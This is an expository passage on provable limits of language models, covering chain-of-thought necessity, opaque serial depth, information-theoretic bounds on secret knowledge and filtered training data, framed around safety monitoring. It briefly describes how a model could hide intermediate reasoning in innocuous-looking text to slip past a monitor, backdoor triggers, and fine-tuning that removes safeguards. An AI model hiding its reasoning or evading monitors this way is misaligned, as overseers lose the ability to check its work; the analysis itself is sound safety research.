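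McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method provably makes a language model's output independent of the order of the options in its prompt, whatever the model's weights are. Attention adds up contributions from other tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Order enters only through the position numbers and the rule about which tokens can draw on which. The method therefore numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting point and stops the options from drawing on one another. The model then cannot compare options while it reads them, but this usually affected accuracy no more than reordering the options in a normal prompt did. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that further training on prompts in this format avoids a loss of performance. The method requires options without labels such as A and B, which would reintroduce the order.

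It is even easier to make an assessment independent of a name. If software replaces each job applicant's name with "Applicant" before the model reads the file, the assessment cannot depend on the name. It can still depend on a school, neighbourhood or email address that suggests the same thing, so the information that reaches the model needs checking here too.

Guarantees like these can also exclude some deliberate misbehaviour. Suppose someone secretly trains a model to favour whichever candidate is listed first. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method would prevent that training from affecting the choice, even if nobody detected it in the weights. But the method would not prevent a model from being trained to favour candidates whose files contain a particular phrase.

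## Limits on what a network of fixed depth can compute

The number of layers in a network limits how much calculation goes into each answer, whereas a built-in symmetry only restricts how answers to different inputs relate to one another. A transformer with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of calculation to produce a token, whatever its weights are and however hard the question is. This is a resource bound on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last.

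Serial depth can be much smaller than the total work. Adding up 16 numbers takes 15 additions, but a team can add them in eight pairs, then add the eight results in pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds. If each person can add only two numbers at a time, a bigger team can't reduce the four rounds to one.

### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

Complexity theory, the study of what computers can do with limited resources, describes such limits with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates, each of which computes a yes or no from the values it receives. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A task belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits can perform it under three conditions:

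- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes. A gate can have any number of inputs.
- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, call circuits of fixed depth shallow. They build on a 2023 theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that the circuit class TC⁰ contains everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It makes no assumption about the weights. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because each layer processes all the tokens in parallel.

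A language model gains computational depth by generating text, because each new token becomes input to the next forward pass. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, can therefore be part of the calculation by carrying results from one pass to the next.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. Their main theorem is that no transformer can exceed the ceiling without the content of its chain of thought, whatever its training. The proof is short:

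1. One forward pass is a shallow circuit.
2. If a fixed number of shallow circuits feed into one another, their depths add up to another fixed number, so the whole is still shallow.
3. Suppose someone erases the finished chain and puts in filler words or a restatement of the question. The long computation that wrote the chain no longer affects the answer. All that remains is a shallow step that writes the replacement and one forward pass that reads it.
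4. The accuracy is therefore at most the ceiling.

If no network of a model's depth can score above 60% on a task without a chain of thought, and the model scores 90% with one, then erasing the chain must lower its score by at least 30 points. Further training could change what the model writes in the chain, but could not raise its score above 60% without one.

Two companion theorems show that the computation beyond a shallow program's reach lies in producing the chain. The first says that a shallow program cannot imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. In the example, the probabilities that the program and the model give to some set of chains must differ by at least 0.3, on average over questions. The second says that once the chain is finished, some shallow circuit can read the answer from it at least as accurately as the model does, since the model's own last step is a single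 pass.

### Five cups and an unproved conjecture

The theorem is of little use for a task until someone knows its ceiling. He and colleagues use a task that is like following a shuffle. Five different cups stand in a row, each token describes a rearrangement, and the model must give the cups' final order. If every rearrangement must consist of an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible rearrangements, which form a group called A₅. There are also 60 possible final orders, so a guess is right one time in 60. A model that writes down the order after each rearrangement can get every answer right.

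He and colleagues credit Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola (2013) with the result that the best achievable accuracy on this task is chance. For transformers of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied, that result depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. NC¹ is the class of tasks that can be solved by circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have at most two inputs. The task belongs to NC¹ because combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as with the 16 numbers, solves it in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. If the two classes turned out to be the same, a shallow circuit could follow the cups with 100% accuracy.

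The task is also as hard as anything in NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every NC¹ calculation can be written as a product in A₅, so if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, every shallow circuit fails on some lists. The failure extends to typical lists because any list can be disguised as a random one. For a random rearrangement $r$, replacing two neighbours $g_1$ and $g_2$ with $g_1 r$ and $r^{-1} g_2$, where $r^{-1}$ undoes $r$, leaves the final order unchanged. Doing this along the whole list, with an extra random rearrangement at each end to undo afterwards, makes the list look random. A circuit that was right on 90% of random lists could therefore solve a hard list by taking a majority vote over many disguised copies of it.

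*TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, lists the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as still open in August 2026. The best proved bound of the relevant kind is for parity, the task of deciding whether a list has an odd number of ones. A circuit of threshold gates (a generalization of majority gates) with depth $d$ needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits, with $c \approx 2.41$. For a depth of 4 and an input of 1,000 bits, that is about 1,230 wires, ignoring constant factors. Proving a bound of the same form for every $c$ above 1, for a task as hard as following the cups, would settle the conjecture.

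One version of this limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture. If the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits and it rounds after each operation, a forward pass falls into a weaker class, AC⁰, which lacks majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Swapping the same two cups twice puts them back where they started, so a circuit that could follow the cups could also compute parity. AC⁰ circuits therefore cannot follow them. Real hardware uses fixed-length numbers, but ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic counts exactly up to about 16 million, so this limit does not constrain counting in prompts of normal length.

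The theorem's larger limitation is that it only describes what happens as lists grow without end. It doesn't give the length at which a circuit of a given depth and size must fail. Combining rearrangements in pairs takes 7 rounds for a list of 128 and 20 for a list of a million. A model with several dozen layers may be deep enough to do this for any list that fits in its prompt, and no known result shows that training can't find such a method.

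### What erasing the chain does to real models

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote a chain recording the cups' order at every step were right at every length. Their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain, and three kinds of reinforcement learning did not change this. Models trained to write fewer steps than there were rearrangements did not solve the task. Models without a chain followed the cups only up to a certain list length, which grew with the number of layers. This fits the arithmetic above, since more layers allow more rounds.

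They also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

These are large effects, but nobody knows the highest score a model could reach on either benchmark in one pass. The models had learned to work problems out in writing, so they were likely to lose accuracy without it, even if a differently trained model of the same size could have answered more of the questions in one pass. The results therefore show how much these models use their chains of thought, but don't establish that every model would need one.

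### Counting the steps in a particular model

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, avoid the problem of endlessly growing inputs by counting steps in actual models. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or applies a function such as ReLU to a single number. They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a huge table of every possible answer would always provide a shallow circuit.

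Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of serial computation between points that a person can interpret. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the opaque stretch is one forward pass.

They work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, leaving out the additive weights $b$:

| Layer | Operations in sequence | Depth |
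|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

The total is 9. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the same method gives a depth of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, each at its maximum text length. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the text length also has little effect, adding 8 steps for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

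These figures are upper bounds. They come from particular circuits that compute what the models compute, and shallower equivalents could exist, though finding the shallowest is probably intractable. An overestimate is the right kind of error for a safety argument, because a model cannot have more hidden serial steps than the bound allows, though it may have far fewer.

The bound depends heavily on the architecture. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden numbers from each token to the next, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Feeding the network's internal state back in place of written tokens also allows much longer opaque computations, and a private memory that persists between sessions removes the limit.

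The bound can change greatly depending on which points are judged interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and refines the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on a draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that represents a blend of the tokens it is considering. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 if nobody can interpret what passes between steps, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure, if people can interpret it.

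Engels and colleagues then tested which assumption was more reasonable. When they restricted each blend to tokens with a probability above 3%, scores on capability benchmarks stayed the same. Most of those tokens were guesses at the final text in or near that position. This is good evidence for the lower figure in this model, but it came from examining activations. So although the steps can be counted without microscopic knowledge, deciding where to start and stop counting requires it. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for later models with different training.

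Their upper bounds on depth are loose. The bound is 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for the one with 31 billion. The first model is a mixture of experts, a design that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had found likely to be shallower than an ordinary network. Because both figures are only upper bounds, they do not show which model is deeper.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training. A point in the model's computation counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, its outputs still come from the same vocabulary, and nobody has altered the model to treat them as another kind of data. By this measure, the depth of open models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. The paper also quotes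 an announcement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The rule is easy to apply because it is based on a model's history and design, so nobody has to read the model's output. But reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought illegible, and its tokens will still count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of whether people can monitor a model.

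### Conjectures about hardness in autumn 2026

An upper bound on a model's depth can show that the model is unable to perform a task only if the task provably needs more depth. Such a proof is a lower bound on the task's difficulty, and complexity theory has relied on conjecture most for its lower bounds. Over a few weeks in autumn 2026, AI systems settled several of these conjectures, not all in the expected direction.

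| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One forward pass of a transformer fits in TC⁰ | Proved |
| Without its chain, a transformer cannot beat the ceiling | Proved |
| Shallow circuits follow the five cups no better than chance | Depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for which no proof is known |
| 3-SAT needs exponential time | Disproved in October |
| A Fourier transform of $N$ samples needs about $N \log N$ operations | Disproved in October |
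| The permanent needs more than polynomial-size algebraic circuits (VP ≠ VNP) | Proved in November |
| P ≠ NP | Open |

3-SAT is a puzzle with $n$ switches and a list of rules, each about three switches, where the task is to decide whether any setting obeys all the rules. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every method takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that this is false, and Anthropic soon published its own refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Its main factor is

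$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$, but very slowly. At a million switches, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the exponent is barely smaller than $n$ even before accounting for the constant hidden by the $O$. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation doesn't make hard puzzles easy in practice. But the many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this task is hard" no longer support their conclusions. One gave a minimum time for finding the largest group of mutual friends in a social network.

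The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, dates from 1965 and takes about $N \log N$ operations. In October, OpenAI's model found a very slightly faster one. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the model's November proof that about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations are both enough and necessary in the standard theoretical model. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that $N \log N$ is necessary if no constant in the calculation is larger than one, and that theorem still holds. As with parity in physics, the mistake was to expect the rule to hold outside the conditions in which it had been established.

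The proof of VP ≠ VNP confirmed what theorists expected. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of a large table, but Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November that no circuits of polynomial size can compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation in October, then raised it to 96% after this proof.

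The new theorem does not help with the five cups. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that circuits limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, so a lower bound for one kind does not transfer to the other. Progress on unrestricted logic circuits is much more modest. Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) that OpenAI's model also proved that checking whether $n$ items are all different requires circuits larger than $n$ by a factor of a power of $\log n$. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to $n$.

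Proofs of this sort are hard for much the same reason as proofs that a network is safe. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that proving P ≠ NP would require showing "that every possible set of weights would fail" on a hard problem, and that every other efficient algorithm would fail too. He sees no good approach. A safety certificate that rests on such a conjecture still has some value, but whoever issues it should state the conjecture.

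### Harmful acts that need few steps

The best safety argument based on a depth limit concerns long, original planning. To sabotage an unfamiliar system, a model might have to work out many steps, each depending on the one before. If it couldn't do that much serial work in one forward pass, it would have to do some of it in its chain of thought, where a monitor could look for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some planning problems.

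Those conjectures concern planning problems of unlimited size, while a monitor needs a result about one plan and one model. Nobody has shown that any dangerous plan needs more than 11,662 serial steps, even when each step can run an enormous number of operations in parallel. The lack of a known parallel method is weak evidence that none exists. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, June 2026) describes a proof that computers can pair off the members of two groups, given who accepts whom, in very few parallel rounds without using random numbers. Researchers had found fast parallel methods that used random numbers decades earlier, but whether any method could do without them had been open since the 1980s.

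Many harmful acts also require only shallow computation. The dosing network that learned a hundredfold overdose has the same depth as the one that learned the correct dose, because only the weights differ. Repeating a password that appears in the prompt requires little more than copying. A model that behaves badly whenever a certain phrase appears in its input only has to recognize the phrase. Even an elaborate plan may need little computation when the model uses it, because training is itself a very long serial computation that can leave its results in the weights.

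A deep calculation has to pass through the written tokens, but it doesn't have to be readable there. He and colleagues point out that their theorems hold even if the chain is unfaithful or illegible to people. In the cup task, a model could record the current order by choosing one of 60 ordinary words at each step, in what looked like a passage about something else. The chain would contain every intermediate result the model needed, but a reader who did not know the code would see nothing wrong.

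Depth bounds are more useful for choosing between designs. Sheffield and colleagues argue that developers should track and report the bound, since it would rise sharply if a company moved from ordinary transformers to a design that feeds hidden states back through a whole text. An increase from about ten thousand opaque steps to several hundred thousand would remove one reason to think the new model can't reason in secret, though it would not prove that the model does.

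## The argument that a model cannot know what its training data lacked

An act that takes little computation may still require specific information, such as a password. If a model has received no information about the password, extra layers or a longer chain of thought will not supply it. Developers who remove documents on dangerous topics from the training data hope for the same kind of protection. Information theory has a theorem of this type that covers every possible network, but the protection it establishes is much stronger for random passwords than for facts about chemistry.

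### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an unknown is the average number of bits of information someone gains by learning it. If outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin has one bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely surprising, and a two-headed coin has none. A password of eight random lowercase letters has $8 \log_2 26$, or 37.6 bits. The formula for entropy in physics has the same form.

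Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, once someone knows $Y$. A note with the first three letters of the password leaves five unknown letters, or 23.5 bits. The mutual information between the note and the password is therefore 14.1 bits.

### The data-processing inequality

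A secret can reach a model's output through a chain:

$$\text{secret } S \;\to\; \text{data } D \;\to\; \text{weights } W \;\to\; \text{output } O.$$

Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that information about the secret can't increase along the way:

$$I(S;O) \le I(S;W) \le I(S;D).$$

To prove the part about the weights, write the information that the data and weights jointly carry about the secret in two ways:

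$$I(S;D) + I(S;W \mid D) = I(S;W) + I(S;D \mid W).$$

The second term on the left is zero because, for someone who already has the data, the weights add only the random choices made in training, which are unrelated to the secret. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(S;W)$ is at most $I(S;D)$. The same argument applies to the step from weights to output.

A companion result limits the chance of guessing the secret. For each possible dataset, take the probability of the likeliest secret, then average over datasets. The min-entropy $H_{\min}(S \mid D)$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of that average, and

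$$P(\text{correct guess}) \le 2^{-H_{\min}(S \mid D)}.$$

The bound holds because the best possible guess is the likeliest secret, and a model has no information about the secret beyond what its training data contain. The bound uses min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the likeliest secret, because ordinary entropy can overstate how hard a secret is to guess. If half of all users choose "123456" and the rest choose 128 random bits, a password has about 65 bits of entropy but only one bit of min-entropy, since an attacker's first guess succeeds half the time.

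A model has a $2^{-128}$ chance, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, of correctly guessing a key made from 128 fair coin flips that left no trace in its training data. If it made a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe, it would have about a one in a billion chance of finding the key. As with the second law of thermodynamics, "cannot" means that the probability is too small to matter.

This claim has all four parts of a physical certificate. The quantity is information about the key, the law is the data-processing inequality, the boundary surrounds everything that reaches the model, and the forbidden event would require 128 bits when none are available. The claim holds for any architecture, depth or optimizer, and it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

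### A random key and a boiling point

To apply the argument, someone has to establish three premises:

1. The training data carry no information about the secret.
2. The model's output depends on the secret only through those data.
3. The remaining uncertainty about the secret is real, and no computation could remove it.

A random key can meet all of them. Suppose a bank generates the key by flipping coins after the developer has finished collecting the training data. The date is then enough to show that no document depends on the key, without anyone reading the documents, much as Dowell's question about a power source was enough in his case. The output depends on the key only through the data as long as nobody puts the key in a prompt, in later training data or where a search tool can find it. Nobody can calculate the coin flips from public records.

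Suppose a developer deletes every document that mentions octane, to keep a model from learning its boiling point. Octane is a chain of eight carbon atoms, and the data still contain the boiling points of the seven-carbon chain, heptane (98 °C), and the nine-carbon chain, nonane (151 °C). The midpoint of those two values is 124.5 °C, close to octane's actual boiling point of 126 °C, so the remaining data contain a good deal of information about the missing fact. Hints can also be scattered across many documents, none of which reveals the fact on its own. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model combines such hints.

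The other premises fail for octane too. A user could put a laboratory measurement in the prompt. Even if the developer deleted every boiling point, the laws of physics would still determine octane's, so a sufficiently good calculation could recover it.

A partial leak weakens the guarantee for a key without destroying it. If the data reveal 100 of the 128 bits, the chance of guessing the key correctly is $2^{-28}$, or about one in 270 million. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single record, can keep such leaks small.

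### Uncertainty that a computer can remove

The premise that the remaining uncertainty is real is the easiest to get wrong. The thousandth decimal digit of π is 9 and could not have been anything else, so its entropy is zero. Someone who has never looked it up might consider all ten digits equally likely and put 3.3 bits into the formula for the guessing bound, but that number would measure only their own ignorance. Data carry no information about the digit, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. The first two premises therefore hold, but the guessing bound is $2^0$, or 100%, which excludes nothing.

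Mathematical theorems work the same way, since the axioms already determine what follows from them. No training data contained a proof that VP ≠ VNP before November 2026, yet AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI found proofs.

Chess strategy also follows from the rules alone. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so a short program can output AlphaZero's large table of weights by rerunning its training. The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. By this and the other usual measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues consider clearly wrong.

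A developer who filters data could reply that real models have limited time. Nobody expects today's chatbots to work out a long chemical synthesis from quantum mechanics in one answer, so deleting the synthesis from the training data may still help. That is reasonable, but the protection then comes from the amount of computation required, not from the data-processing inequality, and it shrinks as models improve.

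### What a limited learner gains

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account, which they call epiplexity. Suppose someone has to send a dataset $x$ in as few bits as possible. She can first send a program $m$ that predicts the data, then send whatever the program failed to predict. The total length is

$$|m| + \log_2 \frac{1}{m(x)},$$

where $|m|$ is the program's length in bits and $m(x)$ is the probability it gives to the data. Now allow only programs that run within a fixed time, and choose the one that makes the average total smallest. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The average of the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner.

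A list of 1,000 random 128-bit keys has almost no epiplexity and 128,000 bits of time-bounded entropy, because no program can compress it. A long run of one repeated line has little of either. Text and working code contain many patterns, so a longer program that predicts them saves more bits than it adds.

A learner with less computing time may need to learn more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and small shapes called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited time can simulate every cell from the rules, but an observer with less time does better to learn how gliders move and collide, even though the rules contain no description of gliders. The second observer's model of the game can therefore be larger than the program that generated the data.

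This explains what AlphaZero gained, but it doesn't provide a quantity that could certify safety. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, whatever the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to a given task. A dataset's epiplexity could be the same whether it taught a model to play chess or to make a poison. The figure also applies to only one computing budget, so it sets no limit on a later model with a larger budget.

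### The elliptic-curve seeds

The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks random to any learner that has limited time and doesn't know the seed, the number the generator starts from. A case from October 2026 shows that this can badly mislead someone who is counting bits.

Elliptic curves underlie much of the cryptography on the internet. The US standards body NIST published a set of them in 2000. Their designers derived each curve by scrambling a 160-bit number, called a seed, which the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story about the seeds' origin was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", which he later forgot.

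A Claude model found the real origin of the seeds. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that they came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. The seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, is the 1,842nd candidate that the generator produces when started from the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, rewrote the procedure and reproduced the published seeds. It is still not known why the standard omits about half of the seeds that the procedure accepts.

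Anyone who tried the right idea could work out where the seeds came from using only the published seeds and the public code of drand48, so no document in the training data had to state it. The seeds also had far less entropy than their length suggests. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have used any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each second, it had about a billion possible seeds, or 30 bits. A secret key made in the same way would look like 160 random bits, but a computer could try every possibility. So someone who claims that a model can't guess a key needs to know how the key was made, but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

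The same count supports an impossibility claim about the NSA. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how a designer with about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed could have produced a curve from a small, hypothetical class of weak ones. The NSA had barely 30 bits, or about a trillionth of the possibilities required. Valsorda concludes that the agency could not have used this technique, whatever anyone there intended.

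### Secrets that only difficulty protects

The seed count rules out a trick in the choice of the curve. It does not show whether curves of this size are hard to break, which is a question about computation.

To make a pair of keys, a computer takes a public starting point on the curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times by a special rule, and publishes the point where it ends up. The secret number is the private key, and the endpoint is the public key. The two points together determine the secret number, so the guessing bound is 100% for anyone who knows the public key. The owner relies entirely on the number being hard to calculate. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. The ceiling on a transformer's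 accuracy in the five-cup task also relies on an unproven assumption, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

In December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to newer cryptography. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in current use. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) points out that the NSA's list of algorithms to check for includes P-256 and other 256-bit curves but not RSA, an older system. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had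 also published an attack that weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, though it poses no practical danger to them.

Even if Valsorda's inference is right, his October argument about the seeds still holds, because the NSA had too few seeds to choose from, whatever mathematicians discover about elliptic curves. A random key that was never in the training data is protected from a model in the same way. But a dangerous procedure that follows from published science is more like a private key whose public half is in the data.

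### How much a network can store

A network also can't store more bits of information about its training data than its weights take up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) states this as an upper bound on memorization. For 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the bound is 14 gigabytes.

They also measured how much models store in practice by training transformers on random token sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance has to come from memory. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights holds about 3 gigabytes. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space went unused.

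Other estimates differ. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for factual knowledge. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits in small transformers that had to memorize random labels. Their networks had two layers, but two-layer networks in Morris and colleagues' tests stored about four bits per weight, so depth doesn't explain the gap. The task and the training procedure probably matter. These figures describe what a certain kind of training achieved, and a better method might store more, so only the 14 gigabytes is a proved ceiling.

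The number of weights alone sets no such ceiling. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorize labels for $N$ inputs with roughly $\sqrt{N}$ weights, provided the inputs are far enough apart. For a million yes-or-no labels, that is about 1,000 weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. But there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways to assign the labels, so distinguishing them all takes a million bits, or about 1,000 bits per weight. Engineers commonly use only 16.

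Storage limits do visibly affect factual knowledge. Li points out that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, and a model can't derive it from anything else. He asked models up to 1,400 questions about mostly obscure facts and found that scores rose steadily with the number of weights. Across 100 open models, newer ones did not know noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Skills, however, have improved at a given size. On some standard benchmarks, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion.

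Data that follow a rule can also be stored in less space than their length suggests. Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. When the numbers wrap around at 113, memorizing the training answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 weights at the storage rate they measured. The smallest networks that solved the task, including problems absent from the training data, had slightly fewer weights than that, so they must have learned a more compact method than a table of answers.

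A model that can store only 3 gigabytes therefore cannot know everything. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what it could store at their measured rate. But 3 gigabytes still leaves room for one dangerous page, since a page of 3,000 characters compresses to about 3,000 bits, which would occupy some 800 of 7 billion weights. To rule out the page on grounds of space, a developer would need to know the weights in enough detail to show that other material fills the network and that training led the network to store that material rather than the page.

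### Forced errors about arbitrary facts

When facts are arbitrary and missing from the data, the guessing bound has a measurable consequence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, proves a version of it for facts with no pattern behind them, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The result applies to models that have been trained on text but not yet trained further as chatbots. If such a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data reasonably well, its error rate on these facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in that data.

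The proof uses an idea from Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. The model can only guess those, with about one chance in 365 of being right, so it gets nearly all of them wrong.

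A model can avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know, so the theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. The facts themselves are also poorly protected against guessing, since a birthday has only about 8.5 bits of entropy and 366 guesses are certain to include it. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, so it doesn't imply that a model must be wrong about the boiling point of octane, however rarely the training data mention it.

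## What experiments with filtered training data have found

The data-processing inequality does not rule out a model learning a fact that it can infer from the rest of its training data after the documents stating that fact are deleted. Deleting them may still make the fact harder to obtain, and several groups have trained models on filtered data to find out how much harder.

### Language models trained without dual-use biology

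In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress dangerous knowledge, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) usually undo these safeguards. A model that never learned the material should be harder to misuse.

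Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages:

1. A list of technical terms, which another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the data without further checks.
2. A small classifier, which judged the other documents by their content. Running it took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

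The strong version of the filter removed everything the list flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase, the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder test, they also hid the options and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test, while their scores for general knowledge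 and common sense stayed about the same as the unfiltered model's.

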